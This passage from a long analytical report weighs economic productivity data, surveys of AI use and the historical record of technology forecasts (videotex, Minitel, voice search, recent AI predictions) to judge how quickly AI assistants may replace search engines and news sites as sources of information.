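Crafts extended the comparison to steam. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Britain had only about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, and water remained cheaper for most users for a long time. Any important effects of steam on other parts of textile technology came between 1847 and 1860. By his estimates, computers and related technology had already contributed more to American growth before 1995 than steam had to British growth in a comparable period. Electricity's contribution up to the 1920s was only about half that of computers. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected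 so much from computers so soon.

In these cases, the benefits of a major technology tended to arrive late, after about 80 years for steam, about 40 for electricity and perhaps 15 for the personal computer. However, economists chose these cases because the technologies turned out to be important. A technology that spread widely but never justified the cost of reorganisation would have looked the same in its early decades.

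### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how reorganisation can distort productivity statistics while it is happening. When a firm adopts a major technology, it also has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and design new products. This work creates assets that will be useful for years, but national accounts mostly record its costs and leave the assets out.

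Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and rebuild the firm's procedures around AI, creating ten units' worth of hidden assets each year. From the following year, every ten units of hidden assets add two units of output.

| Year | Workers serving customers | Hidden assets at start of year | Measured output per worker | Including new hidden assets |
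|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Measured productivity drops by 10% in the first year, although the workers produce as much as before. In the third year it rises by 13%, while the full measure rises by only 2%. On a graph, the dip and then the rise above the starting level look like a J.

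In the first year, statisticians miss part of the output, so measured TFP is too low. In the third year, measured TFP is too high, because they count the 4% rise in output from the same workers as a gain in efficiency, when it is the return on assets they never recorded. If the firm later did just enough work each year to keep those assets up to date, the missing output and the missing input would roughly cancel out, and measured growth would be right again.

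Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock market valuations to estimate the hidden assets of real firms. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, some of the difference may be trained staff and better procedures. In a later version, they estimate that total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017, mostly because of software. They found a small but growing effect from AI.

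This method cannot distinguish a speculative boom in technology shares from hidden investment, which makes it hard to use for AI today. The J-curve is also hard to test early on, because one would expect weak productivity growth whether firms were building valuable assets or wasting their money.

### The figures for 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% during the quarter, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate of the yearly rise, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, was 2.1%.

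| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Optimists can point out that productivity growth since 2019 has been about 50% faster than in the previous business cycle, and that the latest quarter was strong. However, the 2.3% rate is almost exactly the average since 1947, and the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the disruption of the pandemic. Manufacturing productivity also fell slightly over the past year. The data do not separate AI's effect from everything else that changed.

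Surveys of workers help explain why an effect would be hard to see. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans four times between August 2025 and May 2026, asking which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did and which they used generative AI for. They found that use was "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but only one occupation in six exceeded 70%, and no task had a usage rate above 70%.

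In their framework, each task's contribution to the gain in national productivity is its share of all work, multiplied by the proportion of workers using AI for it and by how much AI improves their productivity. The national gain is the sum of these contributions. If 30% of workers use AI for a task and become 10% more productive at it, productivity in that task rises by 3%. If such tasks make up half of all work, productivity across the whole economy rises by 1.5%. Spread over four years, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year, barely more than the revision to the latest yearly figure.

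The obstacles they describe only partly fit David's argument. Some tasks that AI could help with involve confidential data, legal liability or fixed procedures, and firms would have to reorganise to use it there. For example, only 8% of receptionists used AI at work, compared with the 54% predicted from the technology's abilities. But much of the variation in use is between people. The task a worker was doing explained about 11% of it, and adding the worker's identity raised this to 44%. Two people doing the same task often differ because one has learned to use AI and the other hasn't, and a person can learn much faster than a firm can reorganise.

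Surveys of firms also show wide use and small effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, and 39% reported any effect on its operating profit. The companies that reported the largest benefits were nearly three times as likely as other companies to have fundamentally redesigned how they work. That fits the reorganisation theory, but well-run companies may be more likely both to redesign their work and to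 benefit from AI. McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning companies.

Software is the strongest test case because programmers took up AI early and can check its work. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in public projects. They estimate that at the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the new functions (short blocks of code) that American contributors added in the programming language Python. This level of use was associated with only 2.4% more contributions per programmer.

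A sceptic would say that if AI raises output so little in programming, it will do less elsewhere. Daniotti and colleagues call themselves "bullish", because the benefits of earlier technologies also took time to appear. They note that experiments have found larger effects, including one with a 13.6% rise in contributions. Both readings rest on data from before programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents, and the study counts contributions without measuring their value.

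### Changing a habit without rebuilding anything

Someone can switch from a search engine to an assistant by opening a different app on the same phone, and can switch back a minute later, without remodelling a building or retraining staff. Electric motors spread slowly mainly because it was expensive to replace equipment that still worked, and people switching to an assistant face almost none of that cost.

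Only about 3% of American homes had electric light by 1899, and the share did not reach half until the 1920s, about the same time as in factories. Homes were no quicker because they had to be near a power line and have wiring installed. AI assistants reached people who already had the equipment they needed, so more than half of working-age Americans were using generative AI outside work by the second quarter of 2026. National productivity growth was close to its long-run average at that time.

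Weak productivity growth does not necessarily mean that information habits are changing little. Between 2007 and 2019, smartphones spread, and people moved much of their news reading to them and to social media. This was one of the largest shifts in where people get their news, yet American productivity grew by only 1.5% a year over the same period.

Households are not completely independent of firms, however. Bick and colleagues tested whether using AI at work leads people to use it at home. They predicted each person's use at work from how often other people used AI for the same tasks, instead of comparing users directly with non-users. By this method, using AI at work raised the chance of using it outside work by about 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 25 points. The result assumes that, within a broad group of occupations, enthusiasts don't choose jobs with more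 AI-friendly tasks. If it is right, slow change in workplaces will delay some new habits at home, and employers who introduce an assistant will speed them up.

### The organisations that do have to rebuild

The reorganisation argument applies much better to the institutions that supply information. A newspaper has presses, delivery contracts and a sales team, and its website earns money when people visit its pages. If readers get the same facts from an assistant, the publisher needs other income, such as licence fees from AI companies or more subscriptions. Until it finds some, the old business may still cover its costs, which is a reason to keep it running, much as mill owners kept their water wheels.

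Schools set essays and homework on the assumption that finding and writing up information takes effort. A pupil can start using an AI assistant in an evening, but a school has to redesign assignments and retrain teachers, and exam boards may need years to change a syllabus. Libraries have catalogues, database licences and enquiry desks designed for people who search for documents, and most can change them only as contracts expire and budgets allow.

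Advertisers on search engines choose keywords and often pay for each click. A conversation with an assistant has no fixed keyword, and the person may never click on anything, so advertisers need new ways to buy ads and to tell whether they worked. This adjustment may be quicker than the others, since by June 2026 about a quarter of American desktop chats with ChatGPT carried ads.

These delays could affect how far people switch to assistants. An assistant can explain an old topic from what is already published, but it can't cover today's news until someone reports it. If publishers lose income before they can replace it, assistants will have less fresh reporting to draw on, and people who want the news will have a reason to go elsewhere. Publishers can also block AI companies from their sites or demand payment. Slow reorganisation is therefore more likely to delay the use of assistants as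 a main source of news than their use for questions about recipes or tax rules.

### What free answers are worth

GDP, the standard measure of a country's output, counts goods and services mainly at the price people pay for them. If someone finds a free answer in one minute instead of ten, GDP does not record the nine minutes saved. GDP can even fall when a family cancels its subscription to a reference service because a free assistant is good enough, although the family may be better informed.

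Economists try to measure this missing value by asking how much money people would need to give up a service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered thousands of Americans such choices in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019). The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year and about $8,400 to go without email.

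Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the approach to generative AI in 2025. The average user wanted $98 to give it up for a month, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million American users. AI companies' revenue from those users was around $7 billion. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026, which is still only about half a percent of American GDP.

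These amounts are uncertain. People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few very keen users can raise an average. Only part of the amount is a gain from AI to society, because some of it replaces value that people used to get from search engines, websites and each other. The income those websites lose would also have to be subtracted.

The average of $98 a month that users wanted for giving up AI assistants comes to less than $1,200 a year, about a fifteenth of what the median person wanted for giving up search engines. The comparison is rough, because the surveys took place years apart and the amount people want for giving something up for a month can't simply be multiplied by twelve. But a gap that large suggests that users in 2025 could have gone back to their old ways of finding information fairly easily, which fits with how few of them had made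 an assistant their main source. If repeated surveys showed the two amounts converging, that would be better evidence of growing dependence than any productivity figure.

### Using the paradox in a forecast

Personal computers took about 14 years to raise productivity growth, from 1981 to the mid-1990s, and electricity took 38, from 1881 to 1919. Adding these delays to ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2036 and 2060, but those are dates for a rise in measured productivity, not for when most people first turn to an assistant with a question. Adding adoption lags to the release date is the same mistake, because they are also delays to a different event.

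Neither weak nor strong productivity figures are a reason to change the forecast date for AI assistants replacing older ways of finding information. A company could, for example, raise productivity by using AI to process invoices without changing where anyone gets information. The paradox does give forecasters reason not to assume that publishers, schools and advertisers will adapt as fast as their audiences, and so to forecast individual habits and institutional arrangements separately.

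## The record of past predictions

Forecasters have been saying since at least the early 1980s that the public would soon get its news and answers from a screen. Some gave a figure and a date, so their forecasts can now be checked. Gartner's forecast of a 25% fall in searching and PwC's forecast that e-books would overtake print both failed. But well-known failures are a biased sample, because people have little reason to remember a cautious forecast that came true. Studies that score long lists of forecasts give a fairer hit rate. Individual cases are still useful because they show how much the score can depend on what the forecaster's words meant.

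### Home terminals in the United States

In June 1982 the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California, published *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*. The US National Science Foundation had paid $250,000 for the study. Teletext sent pages of text one way, to a television set. Videotex was two-way, usually over the telephone line, so a household could ask for a particular page, send a message or order goods.

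The study's best-known forecast was that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. This figure comes from a New York Times story shared on the HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an early electronic mailing list. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reports that close to 40% of households could be using teletext by the early 1990s. These may be separate estimates. The researchers also expected two-way cable television to spread from 60,000 homes in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982). That would have required growth of about 77% a year.

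The 40% figure was a judgement about how much of the potential market would adopt the service. The researchers counted every household with a television or a telephone as a potential customer, which was more than 98% of all households. They thought the speed of adoption would depend mainly on advertisers, whose money would bring down the price.

Within days of the Times story, Lauren Weinstein, a reader of the mailing list, had picked out several weak points. Weinstein had three teletext services at home for free as part of a project, and doubted that ordinary consumers would pay for them. Advertisers wanted better graphics than the systems could show, so users would probably have to bear the cost. Most trials were free, and Weinstein expected acceptance to change sharply once companies began to charge.

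The largest American test began in Miami on 30 October 1983, when the newspaper company Knight Ridder and the telephone company AT&T launched Viewtron. According to the website of the journalism institute Poynter (2003), customers at first needed a television set, a telephone line and a terminal that cost $600 to $900 and did nothing else, and they paid $12 a month after a free first month, plus $1 an hour for the call. They could read the next day's Miami Herald the night before, look up flights, check a bank account and order a meal. After a year Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers.

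In 1985 Knight Ridder started selling software that let people connect to its videotext service from a personal computer they already owned. Subscriptions then rose from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). Knight Ridder still closed the service in March 1986 because it was losing money, after spending more than $50 million. A forecaster who had only the two subscription figures would have expected the service to succeed.

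Times Mirror, which owned the Los Angeles Times, had much the same experience with its Gateway service. Gateway's former managing editor described it in *The Videotex Debacle* (American Journalism Review, 1994). The company first tested the system free in 300 households, and learned that people liked it but not how much they would pay or how much trouble they would put up with. Once Gateway charged, about 60% of subscribers left each month. At that rate, the average subscriber would stay for less than two months.

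Most American videotex services had closed by the end of the 1980s, so hardly any households had one in 2000. If "videotex" meant those services, the forecast failed completely. But the researchers also used the word for any system that brings electronic information into the home, a definition that covers the internet. In August 2000, 41.5% of American households had internet access, according to Nextgov's *Groups still falling through the Net* (2000), so on that reading the 18-year forecast was off by less than two percentage points.

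The match was partly luck. The figure had been 26.2% in December 1998, so the same forecast dated 20 months earlier would have been about 14 points too high. The forecasts for nearer dates were also far too early, since cable companies did not sell two-way services to many homes until the late 1990s. Other forecasters made a similar mistake. Poynter cites a study by the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton that forecast electronic retailing would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s. American online retail reached $70 billion almost 20 years after Viewtron's launch, so the amount was reasonable but the date was more than five years too early.

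The researchers were better at describing what people would do with the technology. According to a later review by the Pew Research Center, they foresaw online messaging and shopping, working from home, personalised news and worries about privacy. They were wrong about regular electronic referendums and the possible end of the two-party system. The 1982 study gave a fairly good picture of life around 2010, but investing at the time in the companies trying to bring it about would have lost money.

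### Minitel in France

Videotex did succeed in France, at the same time and with similar technology. The difference was who paid for the terminals. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* explains that the French telephone ministry ordered millions of them and gave one to anyone with a telephone line who asked. The first service was the telephone directory, which was free to search. Businesses then had an audience to sell to. The ministry added the charges for each service to users' telephone bills, so they did not need separate subscriptions. It kept about a third of the charges and passed on the rest.

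By the end of 1985, France had 1.3 million terminals in use, and the state had lent 1.146 million of them free, according to *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*. Viewtron peaked a few months later at about 20,000 subscribers. At the end of 1999, by France Télécom's estimate, 25 million of France's 60 million people used the network, some of them from personal computers (History of Information's *The Minitel*). That is 42%, close to the share of American households that the Institute for the Future had forecast would use videotex.

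No study of American consumers in 1982 could have shown this difference, because it came from a government's decision to give the equipment away. A phone maker's choice of default assistant would be just as hard to predict from surveys of users.

Minitel also shows that many people can use a service without depending on it. An article in Inference cites a study of May and June 1986 that found people spent 70% of their connection time in chat rooms. Use peaked in 1993, when people spent more than 90 million hours on the services charged to the telephone bill, or only about an hour and a half per person in France that year. Minitel was a familiar tool for looking up a number or buying a train ticket, but most people got their information mainly from other sources. Use declined as home computers and the internet spread, and France Télécom shut the network down in 2012.

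### Half of all searches by voice

In September 2014 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, predicted that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images", according to VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech and images* (2014). He told Fast Company something similar that month, but said it would happen only if progress continued at its current rate. About 10% of Baidu's queries were spoken at the time, and a much smaller share used images. Baidu's finance chief, Jennifer Li, made much the same prediction in November, according to Fortune's *Baidu's CFO on the future of search* (2014), so this was the company's official position as well as Ng's own opinion.

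Ng extended a short trend. Baidu's voice search was about two years old, according to *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019) by Adviso, a Canadian marketing agency, so its share had grown by roughly five percentage points a year. Five more years at that pace would give 35%, and image search would have had to supply the other 15 points. Adviso also points out that the trend came from an unusual population, since many Chinese users had first gone online with a phone and had never learned to type searches on a keyboard.

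The forecast changed as people repeated it. In June 2016 the investor Mary Meeker included it in a widely read annual report on internet trends. It still covered "either images or speech" but now had a fixed date, 2020 (Marketerium (2016)). That November a tweet credited the measurement company comScore with the claim that half of all searches would be voice searches by 2020, and the marketing agency Edit repeated it as comScore's own view. By then people had dropped images, Baidu and Ng's condition about the rate of progress from the claim. It was also more believable because it seemed to come from a company that measures internet use, rather than from an executive whose company was selling the technology.

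ComScore told Clark, a search consultant, that it had never published the forecast. SISTRIX, which sells software for improving websites' search rankings, found no such figure in the comScore presentation that people cited. These corrections had little effect. The polling company YouGov repeated the comScore version, and KommandoTech's *41 Voice Search Statistics You Need to Hear in 2026* still lists it among its key statistics, although it explains the figure's origin further down the page.

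No search engine has published the share of all its searches made by voice, which is the figure needed to check predictions about voice search. The closest figure is Google's statement, repeated in Think with Google (2017), that 20% of searches in its Android app were by voice. SISTRIX notes that Google's count included commands such as calling a friend or setting an alarm. SISTRIX also surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found no significant growth in the use of voice search between December 2017 and November 2019.

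A later survey can be used to rule out the 50% figure. GWI's *4 voice search trends and statistics to know in 2025* (2025) reports that 21% of consumers used a voice assistant each week to find information. Even if these people never typed a search, they would have to search almost four times as often as everyone else for voice to make up half of all searches. The survey may have missed some people who tap the microphone in an ordinary search box, but there would have to be very many of them to change the conclusion.

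Ng's original version also counted image searches, but it was still wrong, at least for Google. Google said in 2024 that people made about 20 billion visual searches a month with Lens. At that rate, visual searches would be around 5% of the 5 trillion searches a year it reported a few months later. Ng may have been closer for Baidu, which has published no comparable figure.

Gartner forecast that, in the same year, people would do 30% of their web browsing without a screen. SISTRIX traced this forecast to a Google article about the habits of people who already used voice search, which did not give the share of people who did. Gartner itself called its assumptions provocative. Marketers used both numbers to sell clients "voice optimisation", and nobody involved had much reason to check them.

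### Scoring long lists of forecasts

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967 to arrive in the last third of the twentieth century. Eight reviewers rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, meaning that the innovation had arrived by 2000. Accuracy varied widely across the nine fields Albright compared. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, and no other field did much better than half.

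That is encouraging for anyone forecasting AI assistants, but the forecasts in these fields were mostly about whether something would exist. Kahn and Wiener, for example, listed pocket telephones but did not say how many people would own one or what the phones would replace.

Forecasts of a technology's effects, such as whether AI assistants will displace search engines and news sites, have a worse record than forecasts of the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened by the 1970s. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and the predictions about effects were significantly less accurate. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all.

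*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later.

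Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found a better record. They judged forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 to be quite accurate overall. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were much more accurate than forecasts about physical equipment. Armed forces decide which weapons to develop, so a forecaster who knows their plans has an advantage that nobody has when forecasting the public's habits.

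| Study | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890 to 1940 | Fewer than half fulfilled, and effects harder to predict than technologies |
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Fewer than half good and timely, but about 80% in computing and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts of many kinds | Short horizons and quantitative methods more accurate |
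| Kott and Perconti | Military technology forecast in the 1990s for 2020 | Quite high accuracy, and highest for information technology |

The studies used different rules and different kinds of forecast, so their hit rates should not be averaged. A hit rate also depends on how bold the forecasts were. Dan Luu, a programmer who scored well-known futurists, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for conservative predictions and for betting against other people's bad ones. Luu found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score. Futurists who score their own predictions tend to be generous. According to the blog Andy Hinesight, its author and some colleagues put their accuracy at about 67%, and Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right.

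Probabilities allow a fairer comparison of forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 90% to an event that never happened scores 0.81, someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The score penalizes bold forecasters heavily when they are wrong and gives cautious ones little credit for being right about something obvious. None of the forecasts about videotex or voice search came with a probability, so they can't be scored this way.

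### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Most recent forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Researchers did somewhat better, and only company leaders were too optimistic, by a small margin.

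Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table groups the items by what they measure.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| **Capability:** score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
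| **Capability:** length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| **Revenue:** OpenAI and Anthropic combined, per year | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **Use:** share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. A single surprise, that AI kept improving at the faster pace it had reached in 2024, would explain all three capability items, so they are less independent than they look. Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published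 an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Only one of the five items concerns how much people use AI, and the error there was modest: the outcome was about 1.4 times the forecast, compared with about three times for FrontierMath, where Todd's deadline had not yet arrived. The share of work tasks is also a weak measure of information habits. LEAP's members and Todd both correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. The large errors on capability don't imply that forecasts of public use are too low by the same amount.

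A much smaller collection gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and by August 2026 only one of the five it could settle had come true. That one predicted a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two records are compatible, because the Ledger collects dramatic statements by famous people, while Todd mostly compared the middle estimates of large groups. The first kind could plausibly be too early and the second too late.

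Forecasts of more distant events have been unstable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, review surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median date moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The date for automating all human labour, which also requires people and firms to adopt the machines, moved from 2164 to 2116, still 69 years after the researchers expected machines to be capable of it. Differences in question wording can shift the answers by another 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few settled forecasts to tell which forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

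### A forecast of information use, scored after a year

At the end of 2025, Felix Simon, one of the researchers behind the Reuters Institute surveys, wrote that "the use of AI as an information gateway will only rise further" in 2026. In November 2026, Simon checked the forecast against the new survey and found it was right.

Simon predicted only that weekly use of AI for information would rise, so a rise of three percentage points would have confirmed the forecast as well as the actual rise of 14. After a year in which that use had more than doubled, a fall would have been very surprising. Simon also helps to produce the survey used to judge the forecast. YouGov collected the answers, so this is not a reason to doubt the result, but an independent scorer would be better for a forecast that was harder to judge.

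A forecaster could have made a more specific prediction using only the 2024 and 2025 surveys. One simple rule is to assume that each share will rise by as many percentage points as it did the year before, and another is to assume that it will grow by the same percentage. The table applies both rules to the 2025 figures.

| Average of six countries | 2025 | Same rise in points | Same percentage growth | Actual 2026 |
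|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI assistant weekly | 34% | 50% | 64% | 51% |
| Used one daily | 16% | 25% | 37% | 28% |
| Used AI weekly to get information | 24% | 37% | 52% | 38% |
| Used AI weekly to get news | 6% | 9% | 12% | 9% |

A forecast that repeated the previous year's rise came within one point of the result for three of the four measures and was three points too low for daily use. A forecast that assumed constant percentage growth was far too high for all four. This test covers only one year, and the winning rule is easy to pick afterwards. Still, a more elaborate forecast for 2027 should be able to beat the first rule, which gives 68% for weekly use, 40% for daily use, 52% for information and 12% for news.

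### Forecasts that are still open

Several forecasts about AI, search and news can be checked in the next few years. Most come from organisations that would gain if people believed them. The 280 media leaders who expected to lose 43% of their search traffic work for publishers that want AI companies to pay for their articles and regulators to restrain Google, but these leaders also know their own traffic better than outsiders do. Semrush, whose software helps companies get noticed in search results and AI answers, used data on marketing topics to forecast in 2025 that AI search would bring websites more visitors than traditional search by early 2028. Gartner, which advises marketing departments, predicted in December 2023 that visits to brands' websites from unpaid search results would fall by at least half by 2028.

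| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media leaders | Search traffic to their sites down 43% | About early 2029 | Seek payment and regulation |
| Semrush | More visitors from AI search than from traditional search | Early 2028 | Sells tools for both kinds of search |
| Gartner | Brands' traffic from unpaid search results down by at least 50% | 2028 | Sells advice on adapting to the change |
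| Todd | 12% of work tasks done with AI | 2027 | Has argued publicly that AI will advance fast |
| American non-users, polled by Pew | 21% at least somewhat likely to start using a chatbot | February 2027 | None |

Google has the opposite interest, since its advertising income depends on people continuing to search, and it has published no comparable forecast. A forecast from an interested company can still be right, but it is more important that someone else checks it. The publishers' forecast is the easiest to check, because Chartbeat already measures search traffic to thousands of news sites. Checking Semrush's would require counting visitors from AI assistants and search engines across many websites, and Semrush is one of the few companies able to do that. Gartner again gave no starting value or source of data.

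None of these organisations has forecast when most people will name an assistant as their main source of information. Semrush's forecast comes closest, but it covers only which service sends websites more visitors. It could come true while most people still turn to a search engine first, if AI summaries on the results page reduce clicks to websites.

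## Why contemporaries misjudge the pace

Forecasts of videotex and voice search were too high, and most recent forecasts of AI progress were too low. People who work in technology often explain such errors with Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, which published the 1982 videotex study.

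### Where Amara's law comes from

The idea behind Amara's law is older than its name. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates Amara's wording to 1978, but also quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who already called a similar saying "a modern maxim" in 1965. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reports that it is unclear when Amara first said it, though colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s.

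Writers who say that people overestimate short-run change and underestimate long-run change disagree about where the short run ends. Licklider contrasted one year with five or ten. Bill Gates contrasted two years with ten in a 1996 passage that WIST (2023) reproduces. In a book that Zender quotes, Ridley argues that people expect too much in the first ten years and too little in the first twenty, and are about right at fifteen.

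Amara's law holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Unless the date separating the two is fixed beforehand, no forecast can count against the law, because anyone can assign an overestimate to the short run and an underestimate to the long run. A test also needs a measurable quantity, which the same people must forecast for dates on both sides of the crossover. If the law holds, their forecasts should be too high for the earlier dates and too low for the later ones.

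Suppose 1% of people use a service and the share doubles every year, while a forecaster expects it to rise by five percentage points a year.

| Years ahead | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 4% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 21% | 16% |
| 5 | 26% | 32% |
| 6 | 31% | 64% |

The forecaster starts too steeply and ignores compounding. Someone who ignored compounding but started from the true first-year rise of one point would forecast too low a figure for every later year. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) similarly argues that excited people forget the mundane reasons why technologies have little effect at first and overlook how consequences compound.

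### The evidence for the law

There is little systematic evidence on how forecasters misjudge pace. Kott and Perconti report that in Fye's study about 38% to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and only 14% at eleven years or more. These success rates don't show whether the failed forecasts were too early or too late. In the same study, events came early about as often as late, which doesn't suggest a bias in one direction, although opposite biases at short and long horizons could cancel out in the total.

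*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tested a formula that extends past trends, using historical data on 53 technologies. Its forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the formula predicted, which is the opposite of what Amara's law implies. However, the law is about human judgement rather than forecasts from a formula.

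The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and scores it every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), none had yet proved too pessimistic, and Brooks worried about having believed too much of the hype. That fits the first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run. But the AI forecasts that Todd scored covered only 18 months and were mostly too low, which contradicts it. The second half, that people underestimate the long-run effect, is harder to test because most studies of forecast accuracy cover only three to five years.

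### Growth that compounds

The best-supported cause of misjudgement is exponential growth bias, the tendency to greatly underestimate how fast a compounding series will grow. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people rising series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to estimate later values. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to estimate less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

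*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* describes the model that fitted those answers. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b at each step, people extend it as though it multiplied by

αe^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles, e^b is 2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people act as if it grew by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. After five steps the quantity is 32 times its starting value, and they expect it to be twice as large.

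As that paper's title indicates, giving people more of the series doesn't improve their answers, but inverting the series does. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people made considerably smaller errors with decreasing series. For example, a report could describe a service's growth from 10 to 20 to 40 users per thousand people as one user for every 100, then 50, then 25 people. Even with decreasing series, only about a quarter of participants who saw numbers met the statistical standard.

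The bias also affects decisions about money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used surveys that asked Americans how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might divide $200 by $1,000 and answer 20%. The true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only until the first payment. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, after controlling for many other characteristics. Underestimating an interest rate is a different mistake from extending a curve too slowly, but Stango and Zinman trace both to treating exponential relationships as straight lines.

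Economic growth gives a closer parallel. Bet On It's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* describes a study in which the correct answer was an increase of 238.64%, the result of 5% annual growth over 25 years. About nine in ten participants guessed too low, and only 10% to 15% came between half and double the right figure. Adding 5% for each year gives 125%, which is just inside that range, so roughly three quarters of the participants or more would have come closer by ignoring compounding.

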